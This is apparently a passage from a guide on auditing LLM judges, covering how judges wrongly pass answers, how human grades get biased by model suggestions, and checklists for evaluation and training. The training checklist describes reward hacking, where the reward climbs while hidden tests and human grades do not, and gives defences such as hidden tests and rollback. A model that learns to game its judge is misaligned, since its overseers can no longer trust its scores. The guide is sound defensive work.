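Unequal corrections can also arise without favouritism. Lee and colleagues explain that a judge's net error depends on the candidate's accuracy, because a weaker candidate produces more bad answers that the judge can wrongly pass. This judge passed 24 of the related candidate's 60 bad answers (40%) and failed 4 of its 140 good ones (3%). With the same error rates, a candidate that was right 84% of the time would need a correction of only 4 points. The two candidates are almost equally accurate, so this effect explains only about 1 point of the 6-point difference.

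When the candidates' accuracies differ more, the developer should compare how often the judge passes wrong answers from each. In this audit, the judge passed 40% of the related candidate's wrong answers and 25% (14 of 56) of the unrelated candidate's. The 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it isn't conclusive either. The related candidate's mistakes might also be harder to spot, which the developer can check on questions that both candidates got wrong.

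### When the human grades are not independent

The correction can only be as accurate as the human grades it uses. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some with a model's suggestions on screen. People who saw the suggestions worked no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to grade the model, its measured accuracy on some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. If graders in the audit could see the judge's verdicts, they would probably overturn fewer of them, and the correction would shrink.

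Hiding the verdicts doesn't stop a grader from asking a chatbot. Paying graders for time instead of volume may help, and supervising their sessions may too. Planting a few errors that chatbots usually miss can also show which graders rely on one.

Developers sometimes use a model to extend a small set of human grades. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that people scored 15 of its 54 code-quality items, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. Every model involved came from one family, so the judge's agreement with the model's labels partly reflects their similarity to each other.

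Some questions have no settled answer. *EuroExec* (2026) had people evaluate models on executives' decisions, and it acknowledges that a different group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. Adding graders can make the average more precise, but it is still the opinion of a particular group. The developer should report who the graders were and how often they disagreed, and describe the result as a preference instead of an accuracy rate. If the graders hardly agree, their ratings do not provide a reliable standard for correcting the judge.

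### A checklist for evaluation

1. Before grading, write down which comparison matters and how large a difference would change the decision.
2. Exclude judges related to any candidate, including through training data, and choose the rest by their measured errors.
3. Let a program check whatever it can, with some tests that the candidate has never seen.
4. Run the judge on planted errors, clean copies and real mistakes by its own model. Repeat this whenever the provider updates the judge, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises.
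5. Pick about 200 answers per candidate at random, or more if small differences matter. Have people grade them without seeing the author, the judge's verdict or an AI's advice. Don't use these answers to improve the judge's instructions.
6. Correct each candidate's score with its own sample, and compare the corrections.
7. Disclose the judge's exact version and instructions, every other judge tried, and all known links between judge and candidate. Publish the raw and corrected scores with their margins, the numbers of wrong passes and wrong fails, and how the graders were chosen.

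*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller list of 45 questions about a judge, including which models and prompts the developer tested before settling on one. None covers how the judge is related to the candidate, so developers should add a question about that.

### A checklist for training

Correcting the average score does not correct the rewards used in training. Subtracting 10 points from every answer's reward leaves the same answers ranked highest, so training would still reinforce answers that were wrongly passed. During training, the human-graded sample serves to warn of grading errors.

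1. Before the first round, test the judge on answers with known verdicts, including the starting model's own mistakes.
2. Base the reward on a program's check where one exists, and keep a second set of tests that never affects the reward.
3. Show the judge only the part of the output it has to grade.
4. Save the model after every round. Then run the hidden tests and new planted errors, and have people grade a fresh random sample.
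5. If the reward rises while the hidden tests or human grades do not, stop, return to the last good version and change the judge or its instructions.
6. Evaluate the finished model with questions and judges that played no part in training.
7. Disclose which model supplied the reward and how it is related to the trained model, what share of the reward came from programs, how many answers people checked in each round, and any rounds the developer had to undo.
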